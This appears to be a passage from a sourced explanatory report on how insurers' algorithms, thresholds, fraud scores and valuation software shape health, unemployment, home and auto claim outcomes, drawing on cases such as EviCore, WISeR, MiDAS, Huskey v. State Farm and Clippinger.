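If the 1.2-second figure is right, no doctor considered whether a particular patient had a good reason for a test that didn't fit the diagnosis. The denials may still have been correct, because such a test may well be unnecessary. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, said that it simply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica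 that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not examined Cigna's system.

### EviCore and the threshold for review

EviCore, which Cigna has owned since 2018, decides prior authorization requests for other insurers and covers about 100 million people. When a doctor's office submits a request, an algorithm estimates the chance that EviCore would approve it. If the chance is high enough, the request is approved automatically. Otherwise, EviCore's nurses and doctors check it against the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can refuse it.

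Five former employees told ProPublica, which was working with The Capitol Forum, that EviCore could raise or lower the threshold for review, which some insiders called "the dial." The company could review only requests with less than a 75% chance of approval, or raise the threshold to 95% if it wanted more denials.

Suppose an insurer's members make 1,000 requests. At a threshold of 75%, 200 go to reviewers. Raising the threshold to 95% sends them another 300. If those 300 have an average score of 90% and the scores are accurate, the reviewers will refuse about 30 that the algorithm would have approved at the lower threshold. The other 270 or so are still approved, but the patients have to wait.

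The former employees said EviCore raised the threshold when it wasn't generating enough savings to justify its contracts, sometimes without the insurer's knowledge, and lowered it again when doctors or employers complained about denials. A company might also raise the threshold because it had noticed unsafe or pointless procedures among the approvals. The 30 refusals could be correct, since automatic approval is bound to let some unjustified requests through.

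EviCore's contracts could give it a direct financial interest in the outcome of its reviews. Some insurers pay a flat rate for reviews, while under other contracts EviCore takes on the cost of the care. For example, if an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore spends less, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. EviCore also promised insurers a return of $3 for every $1 they spent on its services.

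In a statement on EviCore's behalf, Cigna said that it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the people who develop them work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said that it interprets its guidelines the same way for every client. These statements are compatible with the former employees' account, because the dial works by sending reviewers more requests, without changing the guidelines or giving reviewers any instructions.

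Internal documents from CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, support the idea that an algorithm limited to approvals can still affect denials. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital and other inpatient admissions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS considered the model a threat to profits because it approved too many cases that the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because it would have lost too much in savings. The documents do not cover EviCore's dial, but they are the company's own records and do not rely on the memories of anonymous sources.

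ProPublica calculated from EviCore's data that the company had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021. The figure for Medicare Advantage was about 7% in 2022. The comparison is weak because EviCore specializes in expensive procedures that insurers are more likely to question. Denial rates can also miss part of the effect. After EviCore began reviewing scans for Vermont's Medicaid program, which covers people with low incomes, cardiology requests fell by 38% in a little over a year, according to the company's presentation to the state. EviCore says such drops happen because doctors make fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors say the cause is how hard it is to fight the company.

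Regulators have found faults at EviCore, but none of the findings concerned how it adjusts the number of requests sent to manual review. A 2018 CMS audit found that out-of-date cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients. Connecticut's insurance department fined the company $16,000 for more than 77 violations in 196 files. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward the reviewing company for paying out less.

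### WISeR: automated review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. That began to change in January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run through 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the program's history.

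The contractors are technology companies that review a short list of services CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes (materials for covering wounds), electrical nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractors use AI to assess requests and issue initial decisions, but that a licensed clinician must approve any formal denial.

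Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient first, but that only postpones the review. CGS, which processes Medicare claims in Ohio, says in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* that it will suspend such a claim and forward it to the contractor Innovaccer. The doctor then risks not getting paid for work already done.

The contractors earn a percentage of the savings when a request they reviewed does not lead to a paid claim, according to the accounting firm Moss Adams (2026). If a contractor's share were 10%, it would earn up to $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS adjusts the payments for the speed and accuracy of decisions, the experience of patients and doctors, and later health outcomes. It can also withhold payment or expel a contractor for poor performance.

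These safeguards are stronger than any known to be in EviCore's contracts. But the contractor makes money from a wrong refusal unless someone catches it, so how well the safeguards work depends on how many refusals CMS checks and how much it deducts for each mistake.

The published approval rates are for Texas, where Cohere Health is the contractor. According to PYMNTS, which cites Washington Post Intelligence, about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review. About 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first were therefore approved later, and some of those may only have lacked paperwork. Without matching figures from the other five states and their contractors, these rates don't show whether Cohere is strict or lenient, or whether the remaining 16% of requests deserved refusal.

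The clearest complaint so far is about delay. In April 2026, Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system showing that approvals took 15 to 20 days under WISeR, up from one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. CMS gives contractors 72 hours, but its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* notes that requests sent through a Medicare claims processor can take longer. Hospitals have an interest in making the program look bad, but a difference of two weeks is too large to be explained by how they present the figures. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that it has focused on making the process faster and clearer.

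It will also be hard to tell how much WISeR saves. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that skin substitutes dominate spending on these services, largely because of rising prices, which prior authorization doesn't affect. The month WISeR started, CMS changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, and it expects this change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026.

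### Denials before and after automation

The Senate subcommittee, whose majority staff worked under Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Its report includes the share of requests for post-acute care that each company initially denied, which insurers didn't have to publish:

| Requests initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
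|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, so the public figures did not show the increase in skilled nursing denials.

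The company introduced several kinds of automation during these years. It began moving post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement. In early 2021 it also tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review. One factor in the model was how often the company already denied the service. According to an internal committee's minutes, testing led to faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate." The minutes say the rate rose because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. It also approved a tool that points clinicians to relevant passages in the records and saved six to ten minutes per review.

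The timing makes it plausible that automation contributed to the denials, but the figures can't prove that it did. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had already nearly tripled in 2020, before it handed this work to naviHealth. The handover also brought new staff and procedures, as well as software. The government temporarily relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, which makes the years harder to compare. The subcommittee noted that clinicians still made the denials when they used the approval model, and that they denied more requests with it.

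Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was lower in 2022 than in 2019. If nH Predict drove up denials wherever insurers used it, Humana's rate should not have fallen, unless Humana used naviHealth in another way. CVS denied a larger share than UnitedHealthcare in every year, even after UnitedHealthcare's increase.

The subcommittee suspected that UnitedHealthcare was steering patients toward cheaper care at home. The number of home health requests the insurer processed more than quadrupled in naviHealth's first full year. UnitedHealthcare said that it had started requiring authorization for more home services and that patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The data do not show how many of these patients had first asked for a nursing facility. The subcommittee found the denials troubling whether they came from predictive technology or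 human discretion.

### Denials that insurers reverse on appeal

The most recent figures come from the inspector general of the federal health department, who examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing. A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the more intensive facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together:

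| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Out of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers denied 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21 times. The other 98 or so denials stood without an appeal.

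naviHealth handled half of all the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, which also gives naviHealth's denial rates for long-term care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation (68%).

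People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so a 95% reversal rate does not mean that 95% of all denials were wrong. KFF adds that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial because an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's public quality rating. An earlier inspector general's study, which the Senate report cites, sampled prior authorization denials from 2019 for all kinds of care and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Still, when an insurer reverses nearly every skilled nursing denial that a patient challenges, there is a problem with its first review. Even patients who eventually get approval lose time, and KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average.

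The HHS inspector general cited insurers' poor training or supervision of their contractors as a possible cause, and did not attribute any of this to an algorithm. It recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one.

An internal UnitedHealthcare email from January 2023 referred to a "high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. A working group was discussing whether machine learning could flag cases that patients were likely to appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee suspected that the company was more concerned with denials that patients would appeal than with wrongful denials in general. The emails don't show which account is right, but a model that predicts appeals would do little for patients who are too ill or too poorly informed to file an appeal.

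The Senate's and the inspector general's figures both concern admission to a facility. They leave out decisions to end coverage partway through a stay, for which nH Predict is best known. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, contains a 2026 letter asking Humana for figures on those decisions, with similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked how many notices ending coverage Humana had issued in skilled nursing facilities, how long patients had stayed before receiving one, how many appealed successfully, and how soon those who won received another notice. They gave Humana until July 28, 2026, to answer.

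## How do fraud scores and vehicle valuations reduce payments?

Auto and home insurers decide whether to believe a claim and how much the lost or damaged property was worth. Fraud scores influence the first decision, and valuation software influences the second. A fraud flag can delay or prevent payment of an honest claim that the insurer owes in full, and valuation software can reduce the payment for a car by a few hundred dollars even when nobody suspects the owner of fraud.

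### How insurers build a fraud score

A fraud model usually learns from past claims that investigators have labeled fraudulent or honest. It finds features that the fraudulent claims had in common, such as a theft soon after the policy began, and gives high scores to new claims with similar features. The model can learn only from fraud that somebody caught. If investigators spent most of their time on one kind of claim, the data will contain more fraud of that kind, whether or not it was more common.

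Other checks look for links between claims, and might compare phone numbers, bank accounts, repair shops and doctors across thousands of files. If the driver with the neck injury goes to a clinic that treated a dozen people from staged crashes, her claim may score higher. She could belong to the same fraud ring, or the clinic could just be the nearest one to her home.

Software can also search documents and images for edited text, reused receipts or photographs from earlier claims. Even a correct match can mislead. The National Law Review describes a lawsuit by two people who lived together and were burgled at different addresses in 2024 and 2025. Their insurer, Lemonade, covered the first burglary. Their claims for the second listed more than 90 items, including three designer handbags they had also claimed the year before. Lemonade refused to pay and declared coverage void under both their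 policies. The pair say they mixed up their receipts and never got a chance to correct the mistake.

Lemonade automates about 55% of its claims, but the complaint doesn't allege that AI made this decision. Software that checks for reused receipts would flag this kind of claim, and a matching receipt alone can't show whether the pair lied.

A fraud flag can lower what an insurer pays even if the insurer never denies the claim, because the extra paperwork and delay may lead some honest claimants to give up or accept less.

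### Why most flagged claims can be honest

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, yet about three in four of the claims it flags are honest (4,900 of 6,500). Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces more flags than the fraud does. If the insurer cut that rate to 1% without missing more fraud, 38% of the flagged claims would still be honest.

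The detector is still useful because about 25% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims. Investigators who start with flagged claims will find fraud about 12 times as often as those who pick claims at random.

To use this detector fairly, the insurer has to treat a flag as a reason to investigate the claim and base any denial on the findings. It should tell the claimant what looks wrong, let her explain, and pay any part of the claim that isn't in doubt. It should also work quickly, because three months without a car or a roof can seriously harm her even if she is eventually paid.

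Investigators must also be able to disagree with the score. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 4,900 honest claims sent to them, 98 people lose money they are owed. If a high score makes them so suspicious that they reject 20%, 980 people do. The insurer can find out which is happening only if it records how flagged claims end and has someone else recheck a sample of the denials.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

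Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made many fraud findings without any such investigation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the agency's $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. The agency also used MiDAS to review six years of earlier claims, some from 2007.

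A person could lose such a case without knowing about it. In an account published by Michigan Public (2022), David Vela said the agency had sent its notice to the wrong address and treated his silence as a default. The state eventually claimed that he owed more than $25,000. An unanswered letter is poor evidence of fraud, because the person may have moved and never received it.

The state acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made without human review were wrong. MiDAS had produced roughly 50,000 fraud findings by August 2015. The state had confirmed that over 20,000 of them were false and was still reviewing others. The 93% error rate is considerably higher than the 75% in the example above, where an insurer denies every flagged claim.

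The Associated Press (2017) reported on a larger review of more than 62,000 cases. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, roughly 70%, and said it was refunding $20.8 million. The rate was probably lower than 93% because this review included cases in which staff had played some part. The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

Everyone in the larger review had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Most of the uncontested findings in Michigan were wrong, so the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a decision was sound, although insurers sometimes treat a low number of appeals that way. The Michigan result doesn't show that most uncontested health insurance denials are also wrong.

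By then, the agency had changed some of its practices. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) promised clearer forms and said the agency would continue to delay collection while a claimant's appeal was pending.

Compensation took much longer. Three men sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. They said the agency had seized paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, Bridge Michigan reported. A judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*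 (2024). That averages less than $7,000 each, before any legal fees, and the group is small compared with the 44,000 cases the agency reversed.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Michigan reviewed its own findings and published the error rate, but people outside a private insurer may not know whether it uses a fraud score. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, have faced this problem since Huskey sued State Farm in December 2022 under the federal Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination.

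The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm's software separates possibly fraudulent or complex claims, called "high touch," from simpler ones. High-touch claims take longer and require more paperwork. The plaintiffs say that the software disproportionately puts Black homeowners' claims in this group, and that factors such as zip code can act as proxies for race even if race isn't an input. The Northern District of Illinois (2023) noted that they do not accuse State Farm of intending to discriminate.

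The evidence comes mainly from a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with the claim | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Insurer asked for extra material | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The evidence is strongest for the gap in paperwork. According to the complaint, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That probability is less than 5% for the gap in speed of payment and less than 10% for the gap in contacts with staff. The result for contacts is weaker than the 5% standard researchers usually apply.

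These percentages don't show whether the two groups had similar claims. Roof damage may take longer to settle than a burst pipe, and a large claim may need more documents than a small one. The plaintiffs argue that the software is a reasonable explanation because State Farm uses it on every home claim. But even if the claims were similar, the adjusters who handle them after the software could have caused the difference. The survey figures in the complaint measure delay and effort, so they don't show whether Black homeowners were paid less, or by how much.

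Wynn's own experience allows a fairer comparison, because she and a white neighbor, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day. In March 2022 a storm had blown the roof membrane off her townhouse and three attached ones. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer and needed more documents and inspections, and that State Farm covered less of the work. This is only one pair of claims, and State Farm's reasons for treating them differently are not public.

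State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory effect or a violation of the Fair Housing Act. It also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which limits how far federal law can interfere with state insurance regulation. In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the three fair-housing claims and let the third continue. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities. They did not have to prove the connection at that stage.

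According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani ordered the parties in February 2024 to begin by identifying the tools that sort claims. He wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure." State Farm wanted to limit the search to machine learning and AI, but he refused because other algorithms could be sorting claims.

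In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to make the company hand over more evidence. The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026. More than three years after Huskey sued, no court has decided whether State Farm's software treats Black homeowners worse.

### How software values a written-off car

When a car is stolen or too badly damaged to be worth repairing, the insurer treats it as a total loss and usually owes its "actual cash value." This generally means the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller just before the loss. Valuation software estimates this value by taking the prices of similar cars on the market, adjusting them for differences in mileage, features and condition, and averaging the results. If the software has only an advertised price for one of those cars, it may also deduct a percentage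 on the assumption that the buyer would have bargained.

*Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, describes this process for one car. In May 2019, Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan was totaled in an accident. State Farm used a report from Audatex, which has a database of millions of vehicles.

| Step | Amount |
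|---|---|
| Advertised prices of four similar minivans | $15,800 to $18,803 |
| Deduction from each for negotiation | $790 to $940 |
| Average after further deductions for mileage and features | $14,490 |
| Later value set by appraisal | $18,476 |

The negotiation deduction was about 5% of each advertised price. Clippinger accepted the $14,490, then sued over the deduction. State Farm invoked the appraisal process in her policy, and three appraisers valued the van at $14,432, $17,757 and $18,476. Two of them agreed on the highest figure, which was binding. State Farm paid her over $4,000 more, including extra tax.

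In the lawsuit, Clippinger challenged only the negotiation deduction and accepted the rest of State Farm's method as sound. But removing the deduction would have raised the valuation by at most $940, leaving it about $3,000 below the appraisal. Most of the gap must have come from something else, such as the choice of comparable vans, the mileage adjustments or the appraisers' own judgment.

State Farm defends the deduction by arguing that used cars usually sell for less than the sticker price. Clippinger argues that online comparison shopping has forced dealers to advertise prices that leave no room to bargain. Audatex was supposed to skip the deduction for dealers who don't haggle, but some evidence in the case suggests that it sometimes applied the deduction to them anyway.

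Progressive, another large auto insurer, made a similar deduction with a more specific flaw. The Seventh Circuit's *Heather Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Company* (2025) explains that the data company J.D. Power calculated the deduction by comparing advertised and final prices for a sample of cars. J.D. Power first removed sales it considered outliers, including every sale above the advertised price and, until mid-2021, every sale at exactly that price. A company representative said such records would have been assumed to be invalid or to reflect an unusual negotiation.

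Suppose ten cars are advertised at $10,000 each. Four sell for $9,500, five for $10,000 and one for $10,400, so the average sale price is $9,840, or 1.6% below the advertised price. The old rule kept only the four cheapest sales, which raised the discount to 5%. Since mid-2021, J.D. Power has no longer removed all sales at the advertised price. If it removes only the $10,400 sale, the discount is 2.2%, still higher than the actual 1.6%.

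The old rule guaranteed that the data would show a discount on every car. Buyers may well have bargained on many of them, but the method could not have revealed a market in which most buyers didn't bargain. The deduction reduced the valuation of Heather Schroeder's 2018 Toyota Corolla by $655 and of Misty Tanner's 2013 Chrysler by $549. After Tanner objected, Progressive dropped the three comparable cars with the lowest adjusted prices and added $500. Schroeder accepted her first offer and got no increase.

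### US class actions

Few people would hire a lawyer over $655. An appraisal may not be worthwhile either, because State Farm's Tennessee policy requires each side to pay for its own appraiser and half the cost of a third. But if the average deduction were $800, the owners of the 90,000 vehicles in Clippinger's proposed class would together have $72 million at stake. Whether anyone tests the deduction in court therefore depends largely on whether owners can sue as a group.

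In April 2026 the full Sixth Circuit ruled by 10 to 7 that they could not. The majority reasoned that State Farm had promised to pay each car's actual cash value, but not to avoid a particular method of calculating it. Even if a jury found the deduction wrong on average, some owners might still have received full value because another part of the estimate was too high, so the jury would have to value every car.

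The trial judge had proposed rerunning each valuation without the deduction and awarding the difference. The majority rejected this because it would have stopped State Farm from using other evidence of what a car was worth. State Farm's appraiser had valued Clippinger's van slightly below the original payment.

Five other federal appeals courts have refused class actions of this kind, four of them in 2025. The Third Circuit decertified two classes of Pennsylvania policyholders in July 2025, Sellers reports in *Court blocks Progressive class action over auto total loss valuations*. The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one against customers in *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Insurance Co*. Judge Michael Hawkins wrote for the majority that the deduction's "mere existence is not common evidence of liability on its own," according to Bloomberg Government's *Progressive Beats Class Action Bid in Auto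 Undervaluation Suit* (2025).

Claimants have done better where the law prohibits the deduction itself. Washington law prohibited negotiation deductions, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend notes. In *Jama v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (2024), the Ninth Circuit revived the class action over those deductions but refused one over deductions for a car's condition, InsuranceNewsNet's *Appeals court partially overturns judgment in State Farm class action lawsuit* reports. If a deduction is illegal, every customer can point to the same violation, whereas a condition deduction may be right for one car and wrong for another.

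State courts can also reach a different result. An Ohio appeals court upheld a class action over Progressive's negotiation deduction in July 2025, three days after the Third Circuit's ruling (Sellers, *Class action challenges Progressive over total-loss vehicle pricing*). In February 2026, a federal court in North Carolina let a proposed class action against a State Farm company continue but did not approve a class (Patti, 2026, *State Farm Unit Can't Escape Undervalued Vehicle Dispute*). In April, a federal judge in Illinois refused to approve a class in a case against Progressive (Insurance Business, *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss vehicle valuation method*).

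The Sixth Circuit's reasoning fits Clippinger's figures, since removing the deduction would not have given her the appraised value of her van. But it means insurers face little risk from a deduction that is slightly too large for almost everyone. The rulings against class actions did not decide whether the deductions were accurate.

### The UK regulator's review

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK insurers treat customers, reviewed 12 insurers with about 70% of the market in *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024). The FCA compared the insurers' average settlements with the retail prices in trade guides. Some had paid less on average than the guide prices, which the FCA took as a sign that they had treated some customers unfairly.

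Most of the insurers deducted money for a car's condition before the loss. In some cases, they deducted a standard amount for damage without checking how much it affected that car, or deducted for ordinary wear that the guide price already reflected. Most also took 20% off if the car had been a total loss before, even if the earlier damage had not affected its structure.

Some first offers were below the insurer's own estimate of the car's value. The insurers expected to raise these offers if customers objected, even without new information. This favors people who complain, and the FCA was concerned that vulnerable customers would be less likely to do so. Most insurers did not collect basic data on how often they raised first offers, by how much or why.

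In its review, the FCA found no targets or incentives that encouraged staff to undervalue cars. The standard deductions therefore matter more, because they can lower payments even when nobody handling the claim has a reason to pay less. The FCA didn't report how many of these deductions were made by software.

Neither the FCA in this review nor the US regulators who examined Allstate looked at individual cases, but the FCA went on to secure compensation. It contacted six more insurers, bringing its coverage to around 90% of the market, and had already required Direct Line to review five years of claims. The FCA later estimated that about 270,000 motorists would receive £200 million, an average of roughly £740 each. Insurers had already paid £129 million of this to almost 150,000 people. The FCA said that some insurers had made automatic deductions for damage they only assumed was there, and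 that this was particularly unfair to careful drivers. Motorists do not have to complain or sue to receive the money, because insurers must contact those they owe.

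## Who sets the decision logic?

Somebody chose the standard deductions that lowered some payments to British motorists. Several people usually set the decision logic behind a claim score, and they work for different organizations and may never meet. Each fills in details the others left open, and can change what a claimant receives even when the law, the policy and the earlier choices stay the same.

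| Layer | Who usually decides | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and policy contract | Lawmakers and regulators; the insurer drafts the policy | Anyone, or at least the policyholder |
| Claims or medical guidelines | The insurer or a contractor | Their staff, and sometimes doctors and patients |
| Rules or model | The vendor, sometimes with its customers | The vendor, and the insurer in part |
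| Training data and predicted outcome | Whoever builds the model | The builder, and the insurer if its contract allows |
| Thresholds and tuning | The insurer or a contractor | A few specialists and managers |
| Facts entered for each claim | Adjusters or clinical staff, under their managers | People who handle the file |

### From the law to the claim file

A statute or policy usually states what the insurer owes in general terms, such as a car's "actual cash value" or the cost of "medically necessary" care. More specific wording leaves fewer decisions to the software. Romano and Hunter explain that in states with no-fault insurance, where injured drivers claim from their own insurer, Mitchell DecisionPoint reprices medical bills according to the state's requirements. In other states, it uses "usual and customary" charges, which insurers take from a database. If the database puts the usual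 charge for a $200 therapy session at $150, the insurer counts $50 less for every session.

Guidelines turn a policy's general terms into conditions that staff can check. A health insurer might decide that a back scan is medically necessary only after six weeks of physical therapy. If the insurer raises the requirement to twelve weeks, a patient in her eighth week loses coverage for the scan, although her policy still covers medically necessary care. When a contractor such as EviCore writes the guidelines, one change can affect the members of many insurers.

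In a rule-based program, the vendor decides how serious each injury is, but its customers may help. According to Romano and Hunter, CSC and its insurance clients agreed on changes to Colossus's injury codes and severity values at an annual user meeting. If they had cut the points for whiplash by 10%, an insurer that kept paying the same amount per point would have offered 10% less for the pain and suffering. Romano and Hunter call these discussions collusion that antitrust law would forbid in other industries, though they cite no ruling to that effect. Insurers could have good reasons to pool medical knowledge, but it is harder to justify competitors jointly setting values that affect what each of them pays.

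Vendors also write software to order. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told regulators that a claims software company had said insurers provided $500,000 to $600,000 to develop specialty programs. The company had said this to the Federal Trade Commission around 2003, when it wanted to merge with another vendor, so it had a reason to portray its customers as too powerful for the merger to harm them.

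When a model learns from past claims, its builder chooses the claims and the outcome to predict. Suppose people with a certain neck injury settled for $8,000 on average, while those who went to court received $11,000. A model trained on settlements would predict about $8,000, and one trained on court awards about $11,000. Each could accurately predict the outcome it was trained on.

The builder may also misunderstand the data. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, described a vendor that supplied traffic violation records from several states. Insurers used the records without understanding which violations counted under Nevada law. His example seems to concern pricing, but a claims model could contain the same kind of mistake.

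The insurer or its contractor usually sets the thresholds and does the tuning. An insurer that uses Colossus also chooses the region each curve covers, which can be a state, a county, a zip code or a claims office's territory. Suppose 100 claims in a city have settled for $12,000 on average, and 300 similar claims in nearby towns for $8,000. If the insurer combines the areas and tunes to the overall average of $9,000, people in the city get $3,000 less and people in the towns get $1,000 more. Checking total payments would not reveal the change, because the total stays the same. Allstate's practice of splitting regions with large differences would have kept these areas separate.

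The staff who enter the facts can lower a claim's value without changing the program, for example by choosing a milder injury code. Colossus can save every revision of a claim's entries if the insurer configures it to. Romano and Hunter want regulators to require this, so that examiners can check whether a manager told an adjuster to change an entry and whether there was a valid reason.

### Who answered for Colossus?

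The Colossus license is the best-documented example of how a vendor and an insurer divide responsibility. According to Romano and Hunter, each insurer signed an agreement with CSC that made the insurer responsible for all final tuning decisions.

CSC also influenced how insurers tuned Colossus. It ran the sessions in which adjusters set the first values, usually proposed options for retuning, and sold the program that insurers used to change the curve. John Tyler, its director of Colossus services, testified that "you can set tuning to potentially achieve that 15 percent savings." Another executive agreed that an insurer could turn the tuning up and down like a water spigot. Continuum, which owned Colossus before CSC, had projected that Allstate would save about $264 million on injury claims.

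The agreement therefore shows who had the final say, but not how much the vendor influenced the decision. An insurer that bought the program for a promised saving may have had a target in mind before it looked at its own claims. Allstate is still responsible for the tuning because it could have refused, and CSC would still be responsible for the severity points if they were wrong.

Allstate promised regulators changes in 2010, but CSC accepted no comparable duties. Other insurers could keep using Colossus without adopting Allstate's new procedures.

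### Targets and pay as unwritten decision logic

Insurers that license the same program can treat its output very differently. In notes produced in the Hensley lawsuit, staff of Westfield Insurance recorded conversations, some from 1999, with other companies about how they used Colossus. Ohio Casualty required adjusters to use Colossus on most eligible claims and stay within its range unless a manager waived the requirement. The industry called this approach the "hammer". Motorists Mutual opposed the hammer, although its staff needed a supervisor's approval to settle above the range. St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. Grange measured results across the company and considered the program ineffective if payouts did not trend downward.

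These short notes record what employees told another insurer, so they may not match the companies' formal policies. But the employees had little reason to make their practices sound harsher than they were. If the notes are right, the same injury and score could have led to a firm ceiling at Ohio Casualty and a suggestion at St. Paul.

Even a mild approval rule can lower payments without anyone telling adjusters to underpay. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims, each worth $10,000. Its adjusters overvalue 20 of them by $2,000 and undervalue another 20 by $2,000, so the average payment is correct. If supervisors must approve high payments and correct every overvaluation, but nobody reviews low payments, the average falls to $9,600.

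The Allstate memo about tuning Colossus 20% lower, which Romano and Hunter quote, describes a similar gap between formal authority and habit. Adjusters with enough authority could pay above the Colossus range, but the memo said they and the consultants would "want to stay within the Colossus range or below in most cases."

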